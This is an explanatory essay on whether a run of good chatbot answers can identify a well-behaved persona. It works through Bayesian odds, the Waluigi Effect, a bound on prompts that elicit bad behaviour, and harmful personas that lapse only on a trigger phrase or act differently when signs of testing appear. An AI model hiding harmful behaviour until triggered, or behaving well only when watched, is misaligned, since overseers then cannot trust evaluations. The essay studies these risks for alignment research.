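# Whether sequential observations can identify a well-behaved persona in a language model

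## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To generate a reply, a program repeatedly draws a token from the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. The result reads as though a person had written it. Many researchers therefore treat a chatbot's replies as the words of a persona, a character with stable traits and aims, and treat the model as a predictor that assigns probabilities to the different personas that could be producing the text.

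Suppose a chatbot has answered a hundred requests, all of them well. How much more probable is it now that its persona is well-behaved, meaning that it would act well in every situation, including untried ones? The worrying alternative is a hidden harmful persona, which acts well some or most of the time but would do harm in some situations. A well-behaved persona would give a hundred good answers, but a hidden harmful persona probably would too if the situations in which it does harm are rare, so the count alone does little to distinguish them. It also matters whose probability this is, because the model, the training process and a person reading the answers can each "update" on the same hundred replies with different results.

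### How a text predictor comes to represent personas

Language models learn personas during training, without anyone programming them in, because personas help with prediction. People wrote most of the training text, and it is easier to guess the second half of a document if you know what sort of person wrote the first half.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A. Another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a string of ten propositions by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles and then had it generate its own. The generated articles contradicted one another, but each looked like the work of a particular type of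 author: 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type, and 36% only an author who believes everything. A simple classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. That state also affected the output, since the network wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time when Andreas started it from the average state for A-type articles.

For real text, Andreas points to a network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron in it came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, though the network was never given star ratings. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the author, and notes that real models do this much less cleanly than the toy model.

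In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators". According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who worried about AI in the 2010s had argued over which of several designs was safest (an "oracle" that only answers questions, for instance), and janus replied that GPT was a simulator, which was different from all of these. The characters it produced were "simulacra", the older word in this debate for personas, and they can have aims that the simulator lacks.

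*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess the object. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot picks nothing and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. (A model that wrote the object down in a hidden monologue would be an exception.) Shanahan and colleagues think of the chatbot's character in the same way, as a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, which further conversation refines. They take no position on whether the network stores such characters explicitly.

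That paper was mostly about raw models, fresh from pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Commercial chatbots then go through post-training, in which developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in February 2026, extend the persona account to this phase. They make two claims:

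1. During pre-training, a model learns to simulate many different personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and users of the finished chatbot are mainly interacting with that persona.

The Assistant is thus a character that the model produces. Marks and colleagues argue for this from experiments on fine-tuning and on models' internal features, but they leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. On the "shoggoth" view, the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On the opposite, "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters running on it. In an intermediate case, the "router", a fairly crude mechanism switches between personas and so pursues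 a goal that no single persona has, such as keeping the user engaged. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether their account will hold after much more post-training, though they did not find it getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

This affects what you can conclude from the hundred good answers. If something like the shoggoth view were true, you could be certain that the Assistant is well-behaved and still not know what the system will do.

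### Prior, likelihood ratio, posterior

Call the well-behaved persona $W$, the hidden harmful one $H$, and the observed behaviour $D$. The prior is the probability of each persona before the observations, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observations are under $W$ than under $H$. If $W$ and $H$ are the candidates, Bayes' rule in odds form connects the three:

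$$\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(H\mid D)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(D\mid H)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, the prior is 80% for $W$ and 20% for $H$, which is odds of 4 to 1. $W$ always answers well, while $H$ does harm on one request in fifty, at random. A single good answer has probability 1 under $W$ and 0.98 under $H$, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.02 and the probability of $W$ rises from 80% to 80.3%. A hundred good answers in a row have probability $0.98^{100}\approx 0.133$ under $H$. The likelihood ratio is then about 7.5, which raises the odds to about 30 to 1 and the probability of $W$ to 96.8%.

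Suppose instead that $H$ does harm on one request in ten thousand. The same hundred answers now have a likelihood ratio of 1.01, and the probability of $W$ rises only from 80% to 80.2%. The chatbot's record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how $H$ behaves.

The arithmetic also assumes that $H$'s lapses occur at random. If $H$ does harm only when someone asks it to move money, a hundred good answers about cooking have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and the posterior does not change.

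### From personas to the next token

A model outputs probabilities for tokens and never a probability for a persona. The link between the two is a mixture formula. Write $c$ for the text so far, $x$ for the next token, and number the personas $i$:

$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_i P(i\mid c)\,P(x\mid c,i)$$

Each persona has its own probabilities for the next token. The model's prediction is the average of these, with each persona weighted by its posterior. The probability of a whole answer can be calculated the same way. With the first set of numbers above, the chance that the chatbot's first answer is harmful is 20% of 2%, or one in 250. After a hundred good answers, the weight on $H$ has fallen to 3.2%, and the chance is about one in 1,560. It is not zero because the hidden persona still contributes to every prediction.

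Versions of this formula are common. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses "latent concepts" in place of personas. *R²A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on the persona selection model and replaces the sum with an integral over a continuous persona state. It calls the weight "persona selection" and the factor for what the model then writes "persona realization". The paper describes this as a functional decomposition. The formula can describe a model's outputs correctly even if no part of the network stores a list of personas and their weights.

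*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model predicts from the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over hypotheses. In the example, such a model would write purely as $W$, and the one chance in 1,560 would disappear. But its behaviour could change abruptly if later text made $H$ the most probable hypothesis.

### Three updaters

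The model can do the updating itself, inside a conversation. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, don't change. The update happens in the network's temporary activity as it reads the transcript, and it lasts only while the transcript stays in the context window, the limited stretch of text the model can take into account at once. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave an early formal account of this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To continue a document coherently, a model has to infer some hidden property that the whole document shares. Xie and colleagues proved that, for training text produced by a mixture of simple random processes, this kind of inference can give rise to the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

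To "identify" a persona here means that the posterior inside the model's predictions concentrates on it as the text grows, until the model continues as that persona would. Andreas's encyclopedia is a clean case. Five A-type propositions in a row might still come from an author who believes everything. If A and B are equally large and do not overlap, such an author writes five A's in a row one time in 32, so the odds favour an A-type author by 32 to 1, and every further A-type proposition doubles them. The A-type author is identifiable, because an author who believes everything will sooner or later write something from B. (If each proposition is one token, a perfect Bayesian guess after five of them would be right about 98% of the time, which is what the classifier managed.)

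In a live chat with a chatbot, there may be no right answer for the posterior to approach, just as there is no secret object in the twenty-questions game. Each encyclopedia article did have a right answer, because somebody wrote it. In the chat, the hundred good answers that the model conditions on are also its own earlier output.

Training is a different updater, because it changes the weights and so carries over into every later conversation. On the strictest reading, which Marks and colleagues call "fine-tuning = conditioning", each training example works as evidence: hypotheses that predicted the desired reply gain weight and the others lose it. For reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs over others, there is an exact result. Developers often add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the pretrained model $\pi_0$, and measure the drift by the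 Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof: the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between the trained model and $\pi^*$, so it peaks when the two coincide. Read as Bayes' rule, the pretrained model is the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the likelihood. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as counting all the evidence twice. And two outputs that earn the same reward keep whatever relative odds they had before training.

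I would not lean on this too hard as a description of real training runs.

The result describes the optimum, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early. Marks and colleagues also think the strict conditioning view is somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water. Pure text prediction gives no reason to favor either outcome, but the model continued with the one that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the underlying pretrained model typically put the odds near even.

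Training identifies the well-behaved persona if the trained model puts nearly all the probability on that persona at the start of any conversation, before the user types anything. In effect, training sets the prior that the model then updates in context.

An outside observer is a developer, auditor or user who reads the model's outputs and updates their beliefs about it, without changing the model. The observer has a separate prior and can compare thousands of conversations, choose awkward questions, and regenerate a reply to see alternatives. The observer also has to consider hypotheses that are not about characters, such as the router. For an observer, identifying a well-behaved persona means gathering enough outputs to become nearly certain how this particular system would act in situations that have not come up. The observer's conclusion is right or wrong as a matter of fact, even if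 the observer never learns which.

The three can disagree. A transcript may lead the model to treat the speaker as a saint, while the auditor, who knows that the user wrote a flattering description of the chatbot at the top, learns almost nothing from the transcript.

### How the dispute began

In March 2023 Cleo Nardo published *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which named the well-behaved persona a "luigi" and the hidden harmful one a "waluigi", after the Nintendo characters. Nardo described the model as updating on its prompt in a roughly Bayesian way. Nardo conjectured that a chatbot that starts as a mixture of the two will tend to end up as the waluigi and stay there, because a waluigi can imitate a luigi's good behavior, but only a waluigi ever behaves badly.

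## What an exact Bayesian predictor does with repeated good behaviour

Nardo's running example in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* is a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt has him agree that croissants are terrible. Bob may mean it. Or he may secretly love croissants and be afraid of the breakfast police, which is how a novel with this opening would probably go. The argument for a one-way collapse then runs like this:

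1. Some acts are likely for the secret croissant lover and very unlikely for the sincere Bob, such as declaring for croissants.
2. The chatbot is a mixture of both characters, so at every token it has some chance of doing one of these things.
3. If it ever does, that rules out the sincere Bob for good.
4. No act rules out the croissant lover in the same way, because he is pretending to be the sincere Bob and can do anything the sincere Bob would do.
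5. So the mixture can collapse in only one direction, and in a long enough conversation it will.

In probability theory, the harmful persona would be an absorbing state, one that a process cannot leave once it has entered. Nardo called it an attractor, labelled the conjecture tentative, and also cited conversations with Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

Steps 1 to 4 are roughly right, but step 5 doesn't follow from them. As a commenter under the post explained, a process can have some chance of falling into a trap at every step and still never fall in, provided the chance shrinks fast enough. Here it does shrink, because every good act makes the well-behaved persona a little more probable. The commenter added that the argument works only if the well-behaved persona has a prior of zero, and setting the prior to zero assumes the conclusion.

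Nardo replied, "I think you might be right about the maths", and restated the idea more carefully, saying that the weight on the well-behaved persona can only grow slowly and can fall again, while the weight on the harmful one can jump to 100% in a single token and stay there. That is true, but it does not imply that the weight will eventually end up on the harmful persona.

### Two personas and two letters

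Another commenter gave a toy case that shows this. One persona, $W$, always writes the letter A, while the other, $H$, writes A or B with equal probability each time. A counts as good behaviour and B as bad, and each persona has a prior probability of one half. The exact predictor is idealised, in that it applies Bayes' rule without error and uses every past observation. Real models lose earlier observations because their context windows are limited.

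A run of $n$ A's has probability 1 under $W$ and $1/2^n$ under $H$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(H\mid n\text{ A's})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}}=\frac{1}{2^n+1}$$

$H$ writes B half the time, so the chance that the next letter is a B is half of this.

| A's so far | Probability of $H$ | Chance that the next letter is B | Chance of getting this far without a B |
|---|---|---|---|
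| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 75% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 56.25% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 | 50.05% |

The last column never drops below 50% because half of all conversations contain only A's, however long they run. The other half contain a B, usually early. Step 5 implicitly treats the chance of a B as fixed. If that chance stayed at its opening value of one in four, only 0.3% of conversations would get through twenty letters without a B, and the collapse would be inevitable.

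### Why the answer is exactly one half

The text can be produced in two ways. In the first, somebody flips a fair coin at the start to pick $W$ or $H$, and that persona writes everything. In the second, the predictor draws each letter from its current mixture without anyone picking a persona, as a language model does according to the persona account.

These two procedures give every possible text exactly the same probability. To see this, write $w_i$ for the prior of persona $i$ and $M(x_{1:n})=\sum_i w_i P_i(x_{1:n})$ for the probability of the first $n$ letters when somebody picks the persona at the start. The predictor that picks nobody gives the next letter the probability

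$$\sum_i \frac{w_i P_i(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}\,P_i(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=\frac{M(x_{1:n+1})}{M(x_{1:n})}$$

The fraction inside the sum is the posterior. Multiplying these probabilities for successive letters gives $M$ for the whole text, because each numerator cancels the next denominator.

The coin picks $H$ with probability one half, and $H$ eventually writes a B with probability one, so the chance of ever seeing a B is one half. The chatbot has no persona fixed from the beginning, as in a game of twenty questions where the answerer hasn't chosen an object in advance, but no test on the text could show this.

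The same setup makes the posterior a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its present value. (The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.) In the toy case, the probability of $H$ starts at 1/2. With a chance of 3/4 the first letter is an A and the probability falls to 1/3, and with a chance of 1/4 it is a B and the probability jumps to 1. The average of the two outcomes is $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac14\cdot 1=\tfrac12$, which is where it started. This holds for any personas and any text so far, $c$:

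$$\sum_x P(x\mid c)\cdot\frac{P(H\mid c)\,P_H(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c)}=P(H\mid c)\sum_x P_H(x\mid c)=P(H\mid c)$$

Nardo was right that a good act moves the posterior a little and a bad act moves it a lot. But the small moves are frequent enough to cancel the rare large ones, so an exact predictor that generates its own text cannot drift towards the harmful persona on average, however much the moves differ in size.

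A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must also converge. In the toy case the posterior converges to 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, because its average must remain 1/2. The predictor can become certain of $H$ in one step, but it only approaches certainty of $W$.

Nardo linked the one-way collapse to the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when you swap the two distributions. Here the divergence is the average evidence each letter provides, on a logarithmic scale. If $W$ is writing, every letter doubles the odds in favour of $W$, which is one bit of evidence. If $H$ is writing, the average is infinite, because a B is impossible under $W$. The asymmetry only makes the predictor recognise $H$ faster than $W$. Given enough letters, it recognises either.

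Step 5 would be valid for some processes, such as a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on its present one) with finitely many states and a trap that it can reach from all of them. Such a chain will eventually fall into the trap, because its chance of doing so within some fixed number of steps never drops below a certain minimum. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* describes GPT as a finite chain of this kind, because its context window is finite. An exact predictor instead bases its predictions on every past good act, so its chance of falling into the trap keeps getting smaller, with no minimum.

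### How large the harmful persona's prior is

With only these two personas, the chance that an exact predictor ever writes something harmful is at most the prior of $H$, and equals it if $H$ is certain to do harm eventually. In the earlier example, $H$ has a prior of 20% and does harm on one request in fifty, so the chance of any harm over an endless conversation is 20%. Most of this, 17.3 percentage points, falls within the first hundred answers. If those answers are all harmless, the chance of any later harm is 3.2%, which is the posterior probability of $H$ by then.

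So the prior matters a great deal, and the Waluigi Effect in its original sense is a claim about the prior. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* restates it as an inequality:

$$S(\text{waluigi}\mid\text{luigi})\ll S(\text{waluigi}),\qquad S(X)=-\log_2 P(X)$$

Here $P(X)$ is the model's prior for a character and $S(X)$ is the number of bits it takes to single that character out. Nardo argues that nearly all of a character's description specifies the traits themselves (politeness, honesty, political views), and very little specifies the direction of each one. Once you have described the well-behaved persona, you only need to reverse some of its traits to describe its opposite. Text also tends to mention rules in places where people break them. If you read a forum rule against discussing pink elephants, you expect somebody to discuss pink elephants on that forum.

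This is plausible, but the inequality alone does not make the prior large. If flipping the signs takes three bits, $H$ has about an eighth of the weight of $W$, and a predictor with only these two personas will eventually do harm with probability one in nine. If it takes thirty bits, the probability is about one in a billion. Three bits and thirty bits both satisfy the inequality as long as describing $H$ from scratch would take many more. Nardo doesn't say how many bits the flip takes.

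### Rare lapses, and good personas that slip

The $H$ of the toy case is easy to catch because it misbehaves half of the time. If it lapses at random on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of occasions, then $n$ clean acts favour $W$ by $1/(1-\varepsilon)^n$ to 1. Reaching odds of $c$ to 1 from an even start takes

$$n=\frac{\ln c}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{\ln c}{\varepsilon}$$

clean acts, so a persona that lapses a tenth as often takes about ten times as long to rule out.

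| How often $H$ lapses | Clean acts needed for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

These figures assume that a good act is evidence only because it contains no lapse. One commenter on Nardo's post thought it might give more evidence than that. In most fiction with a twist, the author plants subtle hints beforehand, so a passage without hints counts slightly against a twist. A predictor that had learned this would need fewer good acts, but only to discount villains who drop hints before they lapse.

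Step 3 is also too strong. Another commenter pointed out that good characters sometimes pretend to be bad, like the gruff man with a heart of gold, so a bad act doesn't reduce the probability of a good persona to zero. Nardo agreed that some probability would remain, but guessed that it was small. Nardo added that a good character pretending to be bad isn't much comfort, because such a character is still deceptive and, while pretending, will give out the information it is supposed to withhold.

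A more ordinary reason to soften step 3 is that decent people make mistakes. Suppose that $W$ slips on 0.1% of occasions and $H$ on 1%. (Strictly, this $W$ no longer meets the definition of a well-behaved persona.) A bad act is then ten times as probable under $H$ as under $W$, so it multiplies the odds in favour of $H$ by 10. A good act has a likelihood ratio of only $0.999/0.99\approx1.009$ in favour of $W$, so it takes about 254 good acts to offset one bad act. If the odds in favour of $W$ were 100 to 1, one bad act would cut them to 10 to 1, and about 254 good acts would restore them.

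In this version, no single act permanently rules out either persona. If $W$ is writing, some acts count against it, but the evidence favours it on average and, at that average rate, reaches 100 to 1 after roughly 680 acts. If $H$ is writing, the evidence reaches 100 to 1 for $H$ after roughly 330 acts, so the harmful persona is still quicker to recognise, but only by a factor of about two.

A bad act now happens eventually with probability one, whichever persona is writing. A chatbot that eventually misbehaves has therefore not necessarily turned into the harmful persona. The probability that $H$ takes over permanently is still its prior.

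### How often the evidence misleads

Someone who checks the odds after every answer may worry about flukes. With enough checks, perhaps misleading evidence is bound to turn up at some point. An inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 puts a limit on this. Suppose that $W$ is writing, and let $L_n$ be the likelihood ratio in favour of $H$ after $n$ acts. For any $c$ above 1,

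$$P_W\left(L_n\ge c\ \text{for some } n\right)\le\frac1c$$

The "for some $n$" covers the whole run, however long, because $L_n$ starts at 1 and its expected value never rises while $W$ is writing. $L_n$ behaves like the fortune of a gambler who enters a fair game with one dollar and plans to stop on reaching a hundred. The gambler has at most a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, because otherwise the average winnings would exceed the stake.

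The same argument works with the two personas swapped. If $H$ is writing, the probability that the evidence for $W$ ever reaches 100 to 1 is at most 1%. For the $H$ that lapses on 1% of occasions and a $W$ that never lapses, reaching 100 to 1 takes 459 clean acts in a row. $H$ manages this with a probability of $0.99^{459}$, or 0.992%, so the bound is nearly exact here. An observer who wants to mistake $H$ for $W$ at most once in a thousand times can wait until the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1 and stop then.

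$c$ measures only the evidence, so an observer still has to multiply it by the prior odds. The bound applies only to personas the observer specified before reading the text. An observer can always invent a persona afterwards that predicts every word of a transcript perfectly, but the likelihood ratio in its favour is meaningless.

### Whether "good forever" has any probability at all

The argument against the collapse assumes that a persona that stays good forever has a prior probability above zero. One commenter doubted this, questioning why a model's next-step probabilities should come from a distribution over whole lives, one of which is "behave well forever". The commenter suspected that a harmless-looking condition, such as never giving anything a probability of zero, could hold for either the next-step probabilities or the distribution over whole lives but fail for the other.

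That suspicion is correct. Compare two predictors, a fast learner and a slow learner, that have seen only good acts so far. The fast learner puts the chance that the next act is bad at 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, and so on through the squares. The slow learner puts it at 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. Neither of them ever treats a bad act as impossible. To get the chance that no bad act ever comes, multiply the chances of a good one:

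$$\text{fast: }\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac89\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}\cdots=\tfrac12\qquad\qquad\text{slow: }\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdots=0$$

The product stays above zero exactly when the chances of a bad act add up to a finite total.

The slow learner follows Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule that comes from assuming that the persona lapses at some fixed rate and that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand. Because this prior is spread evenly over a continuous range, it gives a rate of exactly zero no probability. After 1,000 good acts, the slow learner puts the chance that the next one is bad at 1 in 1,002, but the chance that the next 1,000 are all good at only about 50%.

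This partly supports Nardo's argument, because the slow learner will certainly do something bad at some point. But one bad act doesn't make it behave badly from then on. If its first lapse is the 1,001st act, its estimated probability that the next act will be bad rises to about 1 in 500, and further good acts lower it again. A permanent collapse would require every persona with any probability to turn bad eventually and stay bad. A prior like that is possible, but it assumes the conclusion.

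Good behaviour forever is also a stronger condition than anyone needs in practice, because conversations end. Suppose a predictor assigns 30% probability to a persona that behaves well for a million answers and may do anything after that. The chance of seeing no harm in the first million answers is at least 30%, just as it would be if the persona stayed good forever.

Another commenter proposed an intermediate case, in which the probability of the well-behaved persona might start at 0.5 and rise, but level off at around 0.8 because new evidence that it isn't a deceiver gets harder to find. An exact predictor would behave like this if $H$ had a one-in-four chance of never lapsing. The chance of ever seeing harm would then be half of three quarters, or 37.5%. In the remaining conversations, the record stays clean and the odds level off at 4 to 1. In the extreme case, $H$ never misbehaves under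 observation and the odds do not move at all.

A deeper difficulty is that you can split the same predictor into personas in more than one way, as a comment summarising a planned follow-up to the post points out. In the toy case, $H$ is an equal mixture of a persona that opens with an A and one that opens with a B. You could also call the whole predictor a single persona that becomes less likely to write a B the longer it goes without writing one. The choice of split changes "the probability of $H$" but not the probabilities of the texts, so the chance of ever seeing a B is one half under every split.

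### When someone else writes the text

So far, the predictor has generated the text by drawing from its own mixture. In a chat, the user also writes some of the text. Suppose a user types the letters in the toy case. If the user types only A's, the posterior on $H$ always falls towards zero, and if the user types one B, it jumps to one. The user now determines the posterior's expected next value, so the martingale guarantee no longer holds. The predictor still applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its mixture no longer describes where the text comes from.

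A writer can also push the posterior the wrong way by accident. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives the example of a prompt that tries to get better answers by describing a character named Jane as perfectly honest, with an IQ of 9,000. Factual text rarely describes anyone like that, so the predictor infers that the text is fiction, and probably bad fiction in which supposed geniuses make silly mistakes when the plot requires it. Jane may therefore answer worse than a character described more modestly. Adding a line to certify that the story is true doesn't help much, because that line is also part of the text, and the predictor has to estimate how likely it is to be true.

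How much text would it take to bring out a harmful persona with a very small prior? Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, answer this with a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The model's score after a given prompt is the average score of the sentence that it would write next. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

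- **Mixture.** The model's distribution over sequences of sentences is $\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$, where $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component with prior weight $\alpha>0$ and $P_+$ is a well-behaved one.
- **Distinguishability.** On text that comes from $P_-$, each new sentence gives, on average, more than $\beta$ units of evidence (in natural logarithms) for $P_-$ over $P_+$, however long the text already is.
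- **Bad behaviour throughout.** The average score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.

The mixture assumption costs nothing by itself, since you can split any distribution in two. The other two assumptions do the work. Given all three, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt of

$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log 4\right)$$

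sentences that brings the model's score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

The logarithm comes from the same arithmetic as the 459 clean acts. Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by about $e^\beta$ or more, so even a tiny prior soon stops mattering. With $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula gives about four sentences if the ill-behaved component has a weight of one in a million, and about seven if the weight is one in a trillion.

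Within this framework, only a weight of exactly zero on the ill-behaved persona gives complete protection. Any positive prior keeps that persona possible when somebody else is writing the text, just as it kept the well-behaved persona possible when the predictor was writing its own.

The theorem shows that a text that triggers misbehaviour exists, not that an ordinary conversation will contain it, so it doesn't support the idea that a chatbot collapses by itself. When Wolf and colleagues extend the result to conversations, the model's own replies make misbehaviour harder to elicit. Early replies most likely come from the well-behaved component, and once they are in the transcript they count as evidence for it. The amount of text that guarantees misbehaviour therefore grows with the amount the model has written. A fixed block of well-behaved text at the start also increases this amount, in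 proportion to the block's length. Sampling $n$ replies and keeping the best one has a much smaller effect, adding only $\log n/\beta$ sentences. All of these lengths are upper bounds, so a shorter text might be enough in each case.

Wolf and colleagues also tested Llama 2 13B chat, an open Meta model post-trained with human feedback. There is no known way to extract a real model's components, so they used stand-ins. For $P_-$ they fine-tuned a copy of the model on statements showing the bad side of a trait, and for $P_+$ they used the unmodified chat model. With agreeableness as the trait, each sentence provided at least 20 units of evidence distinguishing the two. They then gave the chat model increasingly long passages from the ill-behaved copy and measured how far apart the two models' predictions were. The gap shrank roughly linearly over the first three sentences. The chat model's behaviour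 turned bad at about the same length, though some replies still showed attempts to avoid the bad behaviour. Putting well-behaved text at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. A second trait, anti-immigration views, gave similar results.

These results fit the theory but only weakly test its central assumption, that the model's distribution contains a separate component for bad behaviour. Any model that tends to continue in the style of what it has just read would move towards the ill-behaved copy in much the same way, with or without such a component. The estimates of the prior weight, from about one in 66 million to one in ten trillion, also come from fitting a line to an upper bound, using a stand-in for the true component.

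A comparison with the pretrained model is more suggestive, because its estimated $\beta$ was only a fifth of the chat model's on both traits. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also makes it stand out more, so each bad sentence is stronger evidence. If so, post-training lowers $\alpha$, which lengthens the text needed to misalign the model, and raises $\beta$, which shortens it.

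The theorem assumes bad behaviour throughout, meaning that $P_-$ must score below zero on average after every possible prompt. This describes an openly bad persona that happens to have little weight. The restriction matters for Nardo's argument because the theorem as it stands doesn't cover secretly croissant-loving Bob, who gives the approved answer nearly every time and so has a high average score.

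## Harmful personas that behave well whenever they are observed

When commenters under *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* raised the two-letter case, Nardo doubted that a persona that writes B half the time would survive training. Nardo suggested that the remaining harmful personas are deceptive from the start and that each is triggered by a different phrase. Such personas would be harder to rule out by observation, because a good act is evidence against $H$ only to the extent that $H$ might have acted badly.

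If $H$ does harm only when a message contains a certain phrase, and nobody has typed that phrase yet, every good answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, as with the persona that does harm only when someone asks it to move money. Since $1^n=1$, odds of 4 to 1 before the first answer are still 4 to 1 after the millionth. This holds even if the two personas vary their wording and make honest mistakes, provided they do so with the same probabilities. Statisticians call such hypotheses observationally equivalent, and no amount of this kind of observation can identify either of them.

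The equivalence depends on which messages people send. If the phrase turns up at random in one message out of 10,000, $H$ is a persona that lapses 0.01% of the time, and about 46,000 clean answers put the odds at 100 to 1 against it. Clean answers stop counting as evidence against $H$ only if the phrase never appears. Even then, a clean record is evidence about how the system responds to messages like those already sent. A system that did harm on 0.3% of them would have had less than a 5% chance of answering a thousand without doing any.

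### A case with three personas

A realistic prior for a chatbot includes both kinds of harmful persona. For example, it might be 50% for a well-behaved persona, 30% for an openly unreliable one that does something bad on 1% of occasions, and 20% for one that does harm only in response to a trigger that doesn't occur during the observations. After $n$ clean acts, the three weights are proportional to $0.5$, $0.3\times0.99^n$ and $0.2$.

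| Clean acts | Well-behaved | Openly unreliable | Harmful on a trigger | Harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 61.7% | 13.6% | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| 300 | 70.0% | 2.1% | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| 1,000 | 71.4% | 0.002% | 28.6% | 28.6% |

The observations reduce the total probability of a harmful persona from 50% to 28.6%, with nearly all of the fall coming in the first few hundred acts. The probability of the well-behaved persona can never exceed $0.5/0.7$, or 71.4%. The triggered persona becomes more probable even though its odds relative to the well-behaved one stay at 2 to 5, because both gain the probability that the unreliable persona loses.

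In a familiar situation, the chance that the chatbot's next act is bad has dropped from 0.3% to about one in 5.4 million. But if the trigger appears, the chance of harm has risen from about 20% to about 29%. Someone who judges the chatbot by its record will therefore trust it more in familiar situations, where the record is a good guide, and may extend that trust to a situation where the record is no guide.

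A comment on Nardo's post makes the same point about conditioning a model on good behaviour. The commenter wrote that favouring whatever "looks helpful" makes the result more helpful, but also favours harmful things that look harmless much of the time. The commenter added that any harm that still occurs will be weird, because the ordinary kinds have been filtered out. The commenter's most worrying example was a model that comes to predict the output of a deceptively aligned AI, which only pretends to share its developers' aims. The comment takes a similar approach to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023), which treats a language model as a predictor that people steer by choosing what it conditions on.

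Other commenters debated whether this means training *selects* for deceivers, as Nardo had claimed. One pointed out that a persona that behaves well and later starts ranting about toaster ovens would also earn good feedback, yet nobody worries about it. If a persona never behaves differently from the well-behaved one during training, the likelihood ratio between them is one, so it gains nothing relative to the well-behaved persona. Another comment gave an example in which Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser (Nintendo's open villain) each start with a probability of one third. Training eliminates Bowser, so Waluigi rises to a half even though training doesn't favor him over Luigi. The toaster-oven persona would gain in the same proportion, but its prior was so small that its probability would remain tiny.

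### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned this difficulty into a theorem about safety tests. A hypothesis in this framework specifies how a system would act in every possible conversation, and how its actions depend on any available sign of testing, such as a standard safety preamble. The theorem has three assumptions:

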